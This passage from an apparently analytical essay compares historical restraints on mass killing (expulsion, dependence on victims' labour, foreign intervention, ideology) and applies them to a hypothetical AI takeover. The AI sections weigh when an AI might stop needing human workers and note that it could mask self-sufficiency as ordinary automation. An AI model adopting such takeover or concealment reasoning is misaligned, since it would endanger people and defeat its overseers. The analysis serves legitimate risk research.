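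The agreement caused the refugees great hardship. University of Michigan Library's *Being a Refugee Twice* describes them still living in makeshift slums in the late 1920s. It also says that Turkish leaders had hoped to get rid of Istanbul's Greeks at the peace conference. They failed, but no massacre followed in the 1920s. Attacking the Greeks would have risked a new war and the safety of the Muslims in Western Thrace. Most of Istanbul's Greeks left over the following decades, many after a riot in 1955 and expulsions in 1964.

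### The expulsion of the Germans

About 12 million Germans fled or were driven from Poland, Czechoslovakia and other parts of eastern Europe at the end of the Second World War and in the years after. Estimates of how many died run from around half a million to more than two million. The higher figures come largely from subtracting one population count from another, so they include people whose fate nobody knew. Many died while fleeing the Soviet army, before any government had expelled them. Others died of cold, hunger, disease or violence, some of them in internment camps. Even the lowest estimate is far above Valentino's numerical threshold, but most of these deaths do not seem to have been intended.

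The governments that expelled the Germans could have done worse. They had suffered a brutal occupation, the Germans in their power were defenceless, and few outsiders would have sympathised with them. In August 1945 the Allies, meeting at Potsdam, approved the transfers in principle but asked Poland, Czechoslovakia and Hungary to pause them, because occupied Germany could not cope with the arrivals. Expulsions continued in places anyway, and large organised transfers followed in 1946. None of the three governments adopted a policy of extermination because of the delay.

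They wanted the Germans out of their countries and did not much care what happened to them in Germany. The Allies occupying Germany had to accept them, whether or not the Germans there wanted to. Expulsion still damaged the countries that carried it out. According to a review of Browning's work in The New York Review of Books, losing their Jewish and German inhabitants, who were generally more skilled and better educated, set these countries back by decades.

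### What blocked removal does

The killings of 1915 and 1941 happened during wars, when borders were closed and few outsiders could see or intervene. The exchange and the expulsion of the Germans came mostly after the fighting had stopped, when other states were prepared to receive people. Four cases are too few to show which of these differences mattered most, especially since the differences tended to occur together. Comparing decisions by the same government helps a little. In 1914 the Ottoman leaders drove large numbers of Greeks out of western Anatolia, with Greece just across the sea. A year later they destroyed the Armenians, who had no state of their own and whose most likely refuge was Russia, the enemy. But by then the empire was also losing a war, so the lack of a refuge may not be the whole explanation.

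When a ruler wants to expel a group and the border closes, the danger to the group depends on what he would choose next. If he would rather tolerate the group than kill it, he leaves it where it is, as Turkey did with the Greeks of Istanbul. If he would rather kill the group than let it stay, he starts killing, as Hitler eventually did. Both kinds of ruler behave alike while the border is open. A ruler's preferences can also change while he waits, since in 1940 Hitler had approved a memorandum that ruled extermination out.

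Leaders who had already decided that a group could not stay were therefore more likely to kill its members if expulsion was blocked. Blocked expulsion did not always lead to murder. It was also not a necessary step, since Germany killed Soviet Jews without first trying to expel them, and the Ottoman government deported and killed Armenians at the same time.

Removal also works only if the ruler can send people somewhere he does not control. Czechoslovakia no longer had to feed or fear the Germans it sent to Bavaria. Jews in Lodz and Armenians in Syria were still ruled by the governments that wanted to be rid of them, and those governments could treat their survival as a burden or a threat. A dominant AI whose power covered the whole Earth would have nowhere to expel people to. It could move them into a reserve but would still have to guard them.

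## Dependence on the victims' labour

A ruler who cannot expel a group he fears may still keep it alive because he needs its work. In the earlier example of a ruler who could not tell his enemies from everyone else, the outcome depended heavily on how much a living person was worth to him. For most rulers that worth has come from taxes, crops and labour, and economists have tried to determine when it is large enough to prevent a mass killing.

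### Killing for a larger share

In *Strategic Mass Killings*, Esteban, Morelli and Rohner (2015) explain such killing as a way for one group to take more of a country's income. The mechanism is easiest to follow in the simpler model in their 2010 working paper of the same title.

In this model a country has two groups, and one of them controls the government. Everyone works and pays tax. The government also gets income from oil, diamonds or other resources that take little labour to produce. The group out of power decides whether to rebel, and if it does, both sides choose how much to spend on fighting, which sets their odds of winning. Whichever group then holds power divides the government's revenue and decides how many members of the other group to kill. Driving people out has the same effect in the model as killing them.

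The rulers have to leave the other group a minimum share of the revenue. This share grows with the group's size, because a larger group is more dangerous if it rebels again, and because democratic rules or foreign governments may require it. Killing members of the group weakens it and reduces the share it can claim, but also reduces the revenue, because fewer people are left to pay tax.

Suppose that the ruling group has 60 members and the other group has 40, that each person pays 1 in tax, and that the rulers must leave the other group at least half of its proportional share. If they kill nobody, the other group makes up 40 percent of the population and gets 20 percent of the revenue. The ruling group keeps these amounts:

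| Income from resources | Kills nobody | Kills 20 | Kills all 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 70 | 60 |
| 120 | 176 | 175 | 180 |
| 300 | 320 | 332.5 | 360 |

Without resource income, the rulers lose more tax from each death than they gain from a larger share. Esteban and his co-authors show that this holds whatever the sizes of the groups. When resource income is 120, killing half of the other group leaves the rulers slightly worse off than killing nobody, but killing all of it leaves them better off. The model therefore predicts either no killing or as much as the rulers can get away with before other countries step in. When resource income is 300, the rulers gain from killing on any scale.

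Higher productivity protects the weaker group. If each person paid 2 in tax, rulers with a resource income of 120 would keep 256 by killing nobody and only 240 by killing everyone. In general, killing can leave the rulers with more only if the fraction of revenue that comes from taxes is smaller than the fraction of its proportional share that the weaker group must receive. In the middle row of the table, taxes provide 45 percent of the revenue and the weaker group must get at least 50 percent of its proportional share, so killing can leave the rulers with slightly more.

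The same rule means that a fairer division can give a dictator more reason to kill members of a minority, because he must give up more to each survivor. If the rulers in the middle row had to concede only a quarter of the proportional share, they would keep 198 by killing nobody, and would lose money by killing. Esteban and colleagues conclude that outside powers should concentrate on stopping massacres before they demand a fairer division.

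The model fits a large difference between civil wars and wars between states. By one count, which uses other researchers' data, mass killings occurred in 50 of 152 civil wars between 1960 and 2000 and in none of 23 wars between states. Two countries at war share no budget, so the winner can't gain a larger share by reducing the loser's population. But Germany killed millions of civilians in countries it invaded between 1939 and 1945, which the count misses because it begins in 1960.

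A minority that alone faces massacre if it loses will fight harder, as Diodotus told the Athenians. But the model makes another prediction that is hard to believe, which is that the minority fights so much harder that it wins more than half the time, even against the government. This follows from the assumption that equal spending gives both sides equal odds, which is unrealistic for a rebel group facing an air force.

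### What the statistics support

The 2015 article tests the theory on mass killings between 1960 and 2007, comparing first countries and then ethnic groups. Countries that earned more from oil or produced diamonds had a higher risk of mass killing. Ethnic groups were more likely to be victims if their home region had oil, diamonds or good soil. Civil war also raised the risk, while democracy made no consistent difference. Hoeffler (2016) reviews these findings alongside other statistical studies in *Development and the Risk of Mass Atrocities*.

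The result for soil doesn't fit the simple model well. Good soil makes farmers more productive, which ought to protect them, but it also makes their land worth taking. Taking land is a different motive for killing from gaining a larger share of the national budget. When land is the motive, the victims' work protects them only if the killers cannot farm the land themselves or find others to do it.

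Hoeffler warns against reading these results as causal. Atrocities make countries poorer, and poverty may then lead to more atrocities, so the two can be correlated whichever came first. Montalvo and Reynal-Querol found no significant link between resource income and genocide from 1960 to 1999. Hoeffler also points out that rebels commit much of the violence against civilians, and that a wish for oil revenue does not easily explain their violence, since oil companies usually work with governments.

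The economist Chris Blattman quotes a study in which the link between oil reserves and the outbreak of civil war disappears once the researchers compare each country only with itself over time. Oil states may be more prone to civil war for reasons unrelated to oil, and the same could be true of mass killing.

Hoeffler prefers a related explanation, in which civilians are also in more danger when armed groups don't need them. An army that lives off local people needs their food, information and recruits, so it has a reason to treat them tolerably. Oil, diamonds or a foreign sponsor can replace that support. Reed Wood found that rebels with outside sponsors attacked civilians more as they grew stronger, though money from gems or drugs made no difference.

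Neither explanation fits the largest communist killings. Stalin's Soviet Union and Mao's China depended mostly on their peasants, whose grain fed the cities and paid for machinery. In the model, a state that takes this much from its workers has a strong reason to keep them alive. But both states let millions of peasants starve, partly because their leaders misjudged or did not believe how little food the peasants had left. A ruler who depends on people's work can therefore still destroy them by mistake.

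### The Herero in German South West Africa

In January 1904 the Herero, a cattle-keeping people, rebelled against German rule in what is now Namibia and killed more than a hundred settlers. Some Germans wanted to wipe them out. The governor, Theodor Leutwein, wrote to Berlin in February that this would be a serious economic mistake, because the colony needed the Herero to raise cattle and above all as labourers. He thought making them "politically dead" would be enough.

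Berlin put General Lothar von Trotha, who did not have to run the colony's economy, in command. He defeated the Herero in August and drove them into the Omaheke desert, where thousands died of thirst. On 2 October he announced that his troops would shoot any Herero found on German territory and would turn back women and children.

Chancellor Bernhard von Bülow asked the Kaiser in November to withdraw the order, arguing that it was unchristian and impracticable, and that it would ruin the colony's economy and damage Germany's reputation. The Kaiser agreed in December. Labour was one of four arguments, and nobody can say whether it would have been enough on its own. The Kaiser's decision also came too late for most of the victims. Estimates of the Herero population before the war often range from 60,000 to 80,000, and a German count in 1911 found about 15,000.

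The army put the survivors in camps, along with Nama prisoners, whose people had also rebelled, and made them work for the military, private firms and the railways. By the army's own figures, nearly 7,700 of about 17,000 prisoners died between October 1904 and March 1907. Afterwards the government confiscated Herero land and required Africans to carry passes and work for Europeans. As Leutwein had warned, the colony ran short of workers and had to recruit them from the far north and from South Africa, a burden that fell on the settlers rather than on Trotha.

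### Soviet prisoners of war

Germany captured more than three million Soviet soldiers in the second half of 1941. The army fed them far too little to live on, partly because German planners had set aside Soviet food for German soldiers and civilians. Hitler at first refused to bring the prisoners to Germany as workers. He expected to win within months and send his own soldiers back to the factories.

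As the war dragged on, Hitler changed his mind and on 31 October 1941 ordered the large-scale use of Soviet prisoners in the German war economy. The order did not save prisoners who were already too weak to work. In November Eduard Wagner, the army's quartermaster general, said that prisoners who were not working would have to starve. By February 1942 about two million Soviet prisoners had died. That month Werner Mansfeld, a senior labour official, complained that Germany had once had 3.9 million Soviet prisoners available and had only 1.1 million left, so it had partly caused its own labour shortage.

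Death rates among Soviet prisoners fell from the spring of 1942, and those who could work went to mines, farms and arms factories. The historian Christian Streit estimates that 3.3 million of the 5.7 million prisoners died during the war, which would mean more than a million deaths after the policy changed. Lower estimates of the total are nearer 2.5 million.

This is the clearest case of a labour shortage changing a policy of mass death, and it shows how slowly that can happen. The prisoners' work had been valuable all along, but German leaders did not see it until they gave up hope of a short war. They also saw no value in a prisoner who produced less than his rations were worth, and their starvation of the prisoners had reduced more and more of them to that level.

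### Jewish workers

The Holocaust continued despite Germany's labour shortage. In the autumn of 1941 Hinrich Lohse, who governed the occupied Baltic states and part of Belarus, asked his ministry in Berlin whether his officials were to kill all Jews regardless of economic interests, since the army needed some of them in its workshops. In December the ministry answered that economic considerations should as a rule be ignored. In September 1942 General Curt von Gienanth, the army commander in central Poland, protested that the deportations were taking more than 300,000 Jewish workers from industry, about 100,000 of them skilled. He lost his post soon afterwards.

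Work delayed some deaths. The Lodz ghetto, which made uniforms and other goods for the army, lasted until August 1944, longer than any other large ghetto in Poland. But in November 1943 the SS killed about 42,000 Jewish forced labourers in the Lublin district within two days. Prisoners had recently revolted at the Treblinka and Sobibor camps, and Himmler feared more uprisings, so the SS gave up the labour for the sake of security.

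### How strong a restraint labour has been

The need for labour influenced decisions most when the people who needed the workers also made the decisions. Trotha had to win the war but, unlike Leutwein, did not have to govern the colony. Gienanth needed Jewish workers, but Himmler, who decided their fate, wanted them dead and could promise the army Poles or other foreigners instead. The model leaves this out because it treats each group as a single player that receives all the gains and bears all the losses.

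It also treats every member of a group as equally productive. In practice, the need for labour protected people who could work, but often not children, the old or the sick. An official who wanted to keep Jewish craftsmen for their work had no economic reason to object to the murder of their parents.

Even workers' survival was uncertain, and it depended more on their captors' fear of running out of workers than on the value of the work. Suppose a healthy forced labourer produces 3 units a month and needs 1.5 in food and shelter, while a starved one produces 2, receives 0.25 and dies after six months. The master gains 1.5 units a month from the healthy labourer and 1.75 from the starved one. If he can replace the dead for nothing, he does better by starving his labourers. If he cannot replace them, he does better by feeding them as long as he needs the work for more than seven months. Conquerors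 who kept capturing new people therefore had little reason to look after the ones they had, which helps to explain why so many people whom Germany spared for their labour died of it.

The need for victims' labour has therefore restrained mass killing only weakly. It helped to end one extermination order and slowed the deaths of Soviet prisoners, but in both cases only after most of the victims had died. It did not stop a regime that regarded the death of the group as a gain in itself.

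### An AI that needs people

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, argues that an AI would be far more dependent on people than these rulers were. Its computers need electricity from power stations that people run and repair. Its specialised chips wear out after about five to seven years, and making new ones takes a worldwide supply chain with only a few firms at each stage. Much of the knowledge this requires exists only in the heads of experienced engineers. Germany's colonists risked a poorer colony, but an AI that killed everyone today would soon lose the machines it runs on.

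A dominant AI that needed human workers might learn to do all their work itself, but it could not be sure of succeeding until it had tried. AI Impacts thinks people would notice an AI practising chip-making or running its own electricity grid much more easily than they would notice it lying about its goals. The AI might instead persuade or force skilled workers to keep working, but it would need the cooperation of people in many countries. An AI that didn't care about surviving would have none of these problems. It would also have less reason to seize power, although AI Impacts concedes that some people kill others and themselves.

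This is a good argument against a sudden attack by an AI that still relies on people. One reader objected that it misses partial solutions that an AI trying to solve the problem would look for. For example, chips last five to seven years, so an AI would have that long to learn to replace them, and it would have the world's existing computers, fuel and spare parts to itself in the meantime. An attack would still be a gamble, and an AI with long-term goals would have reason to wait until the odds improved.

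An AI that waits until it can do without human labour may not need to practise in secret. Companies want to automate factories, mines and power stations to save money, so people may well give the AI chances to test whether it can run them. AI Impacts assumes that an AI learning to maintain itself would look suspicious, but it might look like ordinary industrial progress.

The researcher Ajeya Cotra has estimated when AI might stop depending on human labour. In a 2026 interview with Asterisk, *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, she describes "self-sufficient" AI as systems that control enough mines, factories, chip plants, robots and power stations to maintain themselves and grow without any human work, physical or mental. Such systems would carry on even if a plague killed everyone. Cotra (2026), in *Self-sufficient AI*, considered this plausible between 2031 and 2036. Other forecasters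 dispute her timing, and the interview came out of such a dispute.

Her definition covers what AI systems actually run, not just what they could run. An AI that could do every job in a power station would still depend on people if people still did those jobs and there were too few robots to replace them. AI could therefore take over most research and office work and still be helpless without electricians and miners. Keeping people in those jobs would preserve the restraint, but their employers would have to pay workers they no longer needed.

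An AI might also depend on only some people. If it needed 50 million workers, to take an invented figure, that would be about 0.6 percent of humanity. Those workers would need farmers, doctors and teachers, so the true number would be larger, but it could still be a small minority. The German authorities similarly kept skilled prisoners alive to work while killing others. The AI's workers would have one advantage over those prisoners, because an AI that could not replace them would be badly hurt if they learned it was killing everyone else and stopped work.

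That power to stop work would protect people but also threaten the AI. An AI that wanted security would therefore try to become independent of human workers even if it had no plan to harm anyone. Once it succeeded, people would lose the protection, though they would also be less of a danger to it.

### Oil states and income without workers

A government funded by oil is the nearest human equivalent to an AI whose income requires no human labour. Hoeffler notes that such governments collect less tax and so face less scrutiny of their spending. Ross (2013) reviews the research in *The Politics of the Resource Curse* and finds robust evidence that oil makes authoritarian regimes last longer.

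Most oil states, however, have not committed mass killings. Kuwait and Qatar have lived largely on oil and gas for decades and share a good deal of the money with their citizens. Resource income removes one reason to spare people, but it does not give rulers a reason to kill them. In the model, that reason comes from the share the rulers have to give up.

An AI that had no use for human work would be like a government whose people pay no tax. With a resource income of 300 and no taxes, the ruling group in the earlier example would keep 240 by sparing the others and 300 by killing them. Killing them would leave the rulers with more however small a share the others had to receive, but it would gain the rulers nothing if the others had no claim to any share.

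The model therefore suggests that people would be in most danger from a self-sufficient AI if they still had a claim on its resources but could not defend that claim. A law giving everyone a share of the wealth AI produces would be such a claim if people could no longer make the AI obey it. Giving up the claim would not make people safe, because they would still need land, energy and food, and an AI that left them none would kill them even if it had not decided to.

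Oil states depend on selling their oil abroad. Buyers can threaten to stop buying, and foreign governments can freeze the money from sales. An AI that used everything it produced would not depend on customers.

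## Outside powers, legitimacy and reputation as restraints

A ruler who has no use for his victims' labor may still hold back because of how others would react. Foreign powers might attack him or impose sanctions. Supporters he depends on, at home or abroad, might abandon him. Governments he has yet to deal with might take his treatment of one group as a sign of how he would treat them. Scholars have studied outside force the most, and their findings conflict.

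### How often outsiders have acted

Kuperman (2008), in *The Moral Hazard of Humanitarian Intervention*, counts 20 states where outsiders had sent troops since 1990 to protect civilians. At least 16 more received peacekeepers or monitors, who usually had no authority to protect anyone. He also lists 16 places that suffered major civil violence in the 1990s. Ten of these are among the 20 states that received troops, although in Sudan the troops went to Darfur, where the war began only in 2003.

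The count doesn't measure whether the troops came in time. It includes Rwanda, where the UN Security Council cut its peacekeeping force two weeks into the genocide and French troops arrived only in late June 1994. The count also leaves out wars that foreign states fought for their own reasons, some of which did more to stop mass killing. Vietnam overthrew Pol Pot because his troops kept attacking Vietnamese territory, and the Allies did not go to war with Germany to save the Jews.

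### Armed intervention and sanctions

The political scientist Matthew Krain compared different kinds of military intervention in genocides and politicides already under way. In passages quoted in Demagogue's *Genocide and Statistics* (2005), he concludes that only interventions that openly challenged the killers, and not impartial ones, made the killing less severe. Even one state or organisation acting against the killers had a measurable effect, and each additional one reduced the severity further. Krain says that policymakers' fears of making the killing worse "appear to be unfounded".

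Michael Broache and Kate Cronin-Furman asked whether the effect depends on who the victims are. They used cases from 1975 to 2008 and measured severity by the number of deaths each year. Peace Science Digest's *Identifying the Most Effective Form of Intervention to Mitigate Mass Atrocities* reports their estimates of the chance that the killing in a typical case will decline:

| | Victims chosen by ethnic identity | Victims chosen as political opponents |
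|---|---|---|
| No outside action | 16.5% | 63% |
| Military intervention against the killers | 22% | no clear effect |
| One Amnesty International report | no clear effect | 66.5% |
| Neutral troops or economic sanctions | no clear effect | no clear effect |

Broache and Cronin-Furman suggest that soldiers can tell victims from killers more easily when the killing follows ethnic lines, but they could not test this explanation. The effects are also small compared with the difference between the columns. Killing of political opponents usually declines whatever outsiders do, so a decline after an intervention is weak evidence in any one case that the intervention worked. De Waal, Meierhenrich and Zilkic likewise criticise the assumption that attacks on civilians will inevitably escalate towards genocide unless outsiders stop them.

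Wood, Kathman and Gent (2012), in *Armed intervention and civilian victimization in intrastate conflicts*, conclude from data on civil conflicts between 1989 and 2005 that the side outsiders support kills fewer civilians and the side they oppose kills more. They argue that a weakening army kills more because it needs more food and money just as it is losing the ability to collect them. It also loses control of territory, which makes it harder to use milder means to stop people from changing sides. The Monkey Cage's *Do Military Interventions Reduce Killings of Civilians in Civil Wars?* (2013) estimates that government killings rise by about 40 percent after an intervention on the rebels' side.

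A reader of that article asked whether wars that were already getting worse might both attract foreign troops and produce more civilian deaths. This serious objection also applies to Krain, though the bias there could be in the opposite direction, because outsiders may prefer to confront killers who are already losing. That would make intervention look more effective than it is.

The two findings may also describe different situations. Krain looked only at genocides and politicides already in progress, in which a government may be killing as many people as it can, so an attack on it can hardly give it a stronger motive. Wood and his co-authors looked at civil wars in general, where many armies have so far killed few civilians and could easily kill more. Timing may also explain some of the difference. Kathman and Wood argue in *Managing Threat, Cost, and Incentive to Kill* that an intervention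 should increase killing at first, because the killers need time to learn that the outsiders are determined. They expect impartial intervention to offer the best prospects of reducing the killing later, which contradicts Krain.

Other researchers doubt that choosing the right side helps. Political Violence at a Glance's *The Case Against Intervention* summarises a study by Dursun Peksen, who found that armed intervention increased government repression whether it supported or opposed the government. Foreign support gives a government more means to coerce people and makes it feel entitled to use them. Repression includes much besides killing, so Peksen's result doesn't directly contradict the finding that supported armies kill less.

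How outsiders use force may matter more than which side they favour. Kydd (2022), in *Penalizing Atrocities*, distinguishes punishing a government for killing civilians from strengthening the weaker side until both must negotiate. In his model, the second approach leads the government to commit more atrocities. Destroying a government's aircraft whenever it bombs a town gives it a reason to stop, whereas destroying them whatever it does only weakens it, and the study of civil wars suggests that weakened armies kill more.

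Economic sanctions appear neither to reduce nor to worsen the severity of mass killing. In a study of genocides and politicides from 1976 to 2008, Krain found no effect from sanctions, however he measured them, or from threats of sanctions. Kuperman expects the threat of prosecution to fail too, because leaders who think a rebellion is about to destroy them will not worry much about a possible trial.

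### Whether hope of rescue provokes rebellion

Kuperman's main argument is that the promise of protection can itself cause massacres. He thinks the prospect of foreign rescue encourages weak groups to rebel, much as insurance can make people careless, which economists call moral hazard. The rescue, in his view, usually comes too late or is too weak to prevent the government's reprisals. Most oppressed groups do not rebel. Of 268 disadvantaged groups in one 1995 survey, only 22 were fighting a sizeable guerrilla war. Kuperman thinks that when a group that cannot defend itself takes up arms, its leaders may be counting on outside help.

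Kuperman interviewed at least a dozen leaders each from Bosnia's Muslims and Kosovo's Albanians. In early 1992 the Bosnian Muslim leaders twice accepted and then abandoned a European plan to divide Bosnia into ethnic districts before it left Yugoslavia. They knew that Serb forces would attack and that their own forces could not stop them. According to Kuperman, the decisive faction expected foreign support to make up for this military weakness. About 100,000 people died before the Bosnian government accepted a similar division in 1995.

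The Kosovo evidence is more direct. Rebel leaders told Kuperman they had never expected to defeat the Serbs and had attacked them partly to provoke reprisals. An Albanian negotiator, Dugi Gorani, said everyone realised "the more civilians die, intervention comes nearer". NATO did intervene in 1999, and the rebels achieved most of what they wanted. Kuperman estimates that about 10,000 people died, and believes that without the threat of air strikes in 1998 the Serbs might have ended the rebellion with a few hundred deaths.

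To illustrate the argument with invented numbers, suppose that a province is worth 10 both to the group living there and to the government. A rebellion would bring reprisals that cost the group 5, and fighting it would cost the government 2. Without help, the group would have a 10 percent chance of winning, so rebelling is worth 0.1 × 10 − 5 = −4 and the group stays quiet. Now suppose there is a 60 percent chance that outsiders will intervene and secure its victory. Its overall chance of winning rises to 64 percent, so rebelling is worth 0.64 × 10 − 5 = 1.4 and the group rebels, even though the reprisals would be as bad as before.

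But the government can see the same 60 percent. Fighting is now worth only 3.6 − 2 = 1.6 to it, so it would do better to concede up to 8.4 than to fight, and the group would accept anything above 1.4. Hope of rescue ought to bring the group better terms without a war, unless something prevents a deal. Kuperman recognises this puzzle and suggests, among other explanations, that both sides believe what they want to believe, or that the government fights one rebellion to discourage others. An uncertain promise of rescue probably does make wishful thinking easier, but in that case the uncertainty is as much to blame as the promise.

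His two cases are also less clear than he suggests. American presidents threatened to intervene in Kosovo as early as 1992, but the large rebellion began only in 1998, soon after a flood of weapons arrived from Albania. He says the weapons mattered because they let the rebels carry out their plan to attract help, but they would have made a rebellion easier even without that plan. His own account also includes evidence that threats restrain governments. He wrote in 1998 that Serb forces were killing at roughly a hundredth of the rate in Bosnia in 1992, apparently to avoid provoking NATO. That restraint ended once NATO was already bombing them.

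Kuperman accepts that interventions have saved thousands of lives and may have deterred other killings. Theorists disagree about whether these benefits outweigh the harm. *The Road to Hell?* (Kydd and Straus, 2013) models whether the promise of intervention makes atrocities more likely. Auger, Chang and Sanders (2017) report that, in this model, intervention can reduce the human cost of conflict if the outsider is strong and neutral enough, but their own model gives contrary results. The conditions make sense, because an outsider who protects civilians without helping the rebels win gives the rebels little reason to provoke a massacre.

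### Supporters and reputation

The political scientist Jessica Stanton (not Gregory Stanton, Valentino's critic) studied governments and rebel groups that mostly avoided attacking civilians. Her 2016 study uses data on civil wars from 1989 to 2010 and examines conflicts in Azerbaijan, El Salvador, Indonesia, Sudan, Turkey and Uganda. She argues that restraint is a deliberate strategy, used by governments and rebels who need support from their own population or from foreign governments and might lose it by committing an atrocity.

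This fits the earlier finding that armies living off local people treat them better than armies with oil or a foreign sponsor. It also means that restraint lasts only as long as the need for support does, and extends only to victims whom the supporters care about. Some supporters may want the killing. Causation could also run partly in the other direction, since a moderate movement will find it easier to win foreign support.

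Publicity about atrocities can damage a government's reputation. Krain (2012), in *J'Accuse!*, found that criticism by Amnesty International, the Western press and the UN's human rights commission reduced the severity of the worst genocides and politicides between 1976 and 2008. Broache and Cronin-Furman found this effect only for the killing of political opponents. Peace Science Digest says a single report could do nearly as much as an army, but the figures it compares come from different kinds of killing. A second report would also probably do less than the first.

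A bad reputation restrains a ruler only if others learn what he did and can manage without him. Britain and the United States remained Stalin's allies after the graves at Katyn were found, because they needed the Soviet army. In Thucydides' account of Melos, the Athenians cared more about their reputation among their own subjects than among neutral cities.

### Rival AIs

If humanity could no longer resist an AI, another AI might still be able to. It might be one that people had successfully aligned, or one that cared nothing for people but did not want its rival to control their land and industry. Even the second kind might save people, as Vietnam's army saved many Cambodians without having invaded for their sake.

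But rivals can endanger the people between them. If research on civil wars is a guide, an AI that was losing ground might treat people more harshly, while one secure in its power would have less need to. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt, who works on AI safety, shares Christiano's worry that AIs racing each other might not accept the delay needed to keep people alive. He also thinks that having more rogue AIs makes it more likely that one of them will benefit from killing on a huge scale. Rivals might instead make peace and divide the world without regard to its inhabitants.

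Kuperman's argument also applies here. People who expected a friendly AI to rescue them might resist a hostile one whose terms they would otherwise have accepted. If the friendly AI came too late or not at all, they would have been safer if they had not expected a rescue.

### AIs that depend on common rules

If several AIs owned property, traded and settled disputes under common rules, each would have reason to fear that a newer and stronger AI could take everything it had. An AI that robbed and killed people would show the others how it treated the weak, and they might punish it to protect the rules they relied on. Older AIs would have the most to fear, because they would eventually be as outclassed as people were.

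This argument is attractive mainly because it doesn't require any AI to care about people. But the AIs could agree on rules that protected only AIs. Human societies have often limited their rules in this way. While the Nazi state was robbing Jews, German courts went on enforcing contracts between other Germans. Every AI could easily tell AIs from humans, so mistreating people need not suggest that AIs would be next.

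People would be better protected if AIs could not exclude them without disrupting the AIs' own arrangements, for example if the same registers and contracts recorded both human and AI property. An AI might then prefer to pay a few human owners rather than reopen the question of who owned what. This would not help people who owned nothing.

### Human allies

An AI that was still taking power might need some governments, soldiers or voters to cooperate. Greenblatt suggests that killing fewer people could help it keep human allies during this transition. Jessica Stanton's evidence makes this plausible, since an armed group that needs support has a reason to behave well in front of its supporters.

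Needing allies protects people differently from needing labour, because allies supply permission and political support and might withdraw them over the treatment of strangers. But allies might also approve of an attack on their enemies, or never learn that an attack took place. The leaders in Van der Maat's account won followers by attacking an outside group. Allies would also face a commitment problem once the AI stopped needing them. If they foresaw this, they would insist on keeping some means of hurting it. An already dominant AI would have no such allies to please.

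### Parties the AI has not met

The most unusual candidate for an outside power is an alien civilisation. An AI that expanded into space might one day meet one, and some of the aliens might care about humanity. They could reward the AI for having kept people alive, or refuse to trust it if it had exterminated its creators.

Greenblatt also considers parties the AI could never meet or communicate with. Suppose the AI and a distant civilisation can each work out, by reasoning alone, how minds like the other's make decisions. The civilisation might devote some of its resources to something the AI wants if it predicts that such an AI would in return spare the humans under its control. The AI would spare them because it predicts that the civilisation reasons this way. A related idea is that the AI could not rule out being in a simulation run by someone who wants to see how it treats people and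 will reward it accordingly.

Even a small chance of reward from an outside party could be enough reason for an AI to spare people. Greenblatt thinks that sparing them would probably take well under a billionth of the resources the AI could eventually reach. If there were one chance in a thousand that some party would give it a hundred-thousandth of those resources for doing so, the expected gain would be ten billionths, at least ten times what the AI would give up.

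A reader who replied to Greenblatt put the chance that aliens would make this difference at only 5 to 10 percent. He argued that kind aliens would make a difference only if they minded the loss of humanity in particular, so much that a trillion happy beings elsewhere could not make up for it. He also thought worlds where people had kept control of AI would be too few to offer much. Greenblatt answers part of this in advance by saying that even a tiny fraction of all such parties could be enough. But the AI would also have to accept this kind of reasoning, which Greenblatt doesn't take for granted.

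The incentive might not save many people even if it were real. A party that wanted humanity to survive might accept a small population in a shelter, and the AI would have no reason to spare more people than it had to. Greenblatt also limits the argument to people who would otherwise die as a by-product of the AI's industry. He thinks very small incentives would do little to stop an AI from killing people to gain or keep power.

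## Whether security reasoning is enough without a hostile ideology

Labour, foreign armies and reputation affect how much a ruler loses by killing a group he fears, but they don't explain why he fears it. Most governments that have faced rebels or disloyal minorities have not tried to destroy whole populations. Many scholars think those that did held unusual beliefs about the people they attacked. The question is whether the same threat would lead to mass killing if the leaders had no hostile ideology, meaning the belief that people are dangerous or guilty simply because they belong to a certain group.

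Historical cases can't clearly show whether security reasoning is enough on its own, because leaders' ideology partly determines how large a threat they see. A government that regards every member of a minority as a traitor will see a much larger danger than a neighbouring government that has the same minority and is fighting the same war but doesn't share that belief.

### Three answers

Valentino comes closest to saying that security reasoning is enough without a hostile ideology, because he thinks that ethnic hatred and discrimination are common and that mass killing rarely follows them. But as Leader Maynard notes, Valentino also thinks that racist, nationalist and radical communist beliefs can give leaders goals that mass killing might serve.

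Straus, in *Making and Unmaking Nations* (2015), gives ideas a larger role. He argues that each state has a "founding narrative" about who the nation is and whom the state should serve, which may be everyone in the country or only one group. According to Sangam's review of the book, *War, Leadership, and Genocide in Modern Africa*, Straus thinks that leaders facing a grave and immediate threat choose genocide only if they already believe the state belongs to one group and see an excluded group as the source of the threat. On this view, neither the threat nor the narrative is enough to cause genocide on its own.

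Leader Maynard thinks that ideas about security are as ideological as any others. He therefore objects to the usual contrast between ideological killers, who pursue a utopia or act from hatred, and pragmatic ones, who want security. In his account, the leaders who turn to mass killing are "hardliners", who believe that certain civilians are a threat, are guilty of serious crimes, and do not belong to the nation. They also believe that killing these civilians is brave and dutiful, will bring great benefits, and has no alternative. Leader Maynard doesn't think these beliefs require totalitarian politics or intense hatred. One of his four main cases is the Allied bombing of German and Japanese cities in the Second World War.

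He illustrates the argument with the Ottoman Empire. Other European empires also feared that their minorities would help the enemy, but did not try to annihilate them. Russia, which was also suffering heavy defeats in 1915, drove hundreds of thousands of Jews and ethnic Germans away from the front. The expulsions were brutal and many people died, but Russia did not try to exterminate them. If war and fear were enough, we would expect more than one empire to have committed genocide.

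Leader Maynard defines an ideology as any distinctive political worldview. Jones, in *Magnanimous or Marauding?*, an article in a student journal, objects that this definition is so broad that almost any motive can be called ideological after the event, which makes the theory close to unfalsifiable. Leader Maynard answers that the reasoning is circular only if the killing itself is the evidence for the killers' beliefs, and he finds that the justifications existed before the violence. That is a fair reply for the four cases he studies in depth. But all four are mass killings, so his claim that leaders with milder views nearly always choose something less drastic depends on comparisons made by others.

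### Which crises lead to genocide

*No Lessons Learned from the Holocaust?* (Harff 2003) examined 126 internal wars and regime collapses that began between 1955 and 1997. Genocide or politicide began during 35 of them. Harff looked for conditions that set these apart from the other 91 and settled on six: recent upheaval, an earlier genocide in the same country, an exclusionary ideology among the rulers, a ruling elite with a distinct ethnic character, autocracy, and little foreign trade. She defined an exclusionary ideology as a belief that justified persecuting or eliminating certain groups, including groups that posed no obvious threat.

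Her model classified 74 percent of the crises correctly. Always predicting "no genocide" would have been right 72 percent of the time, so the model's value depends on how many of the genocides it identifies.

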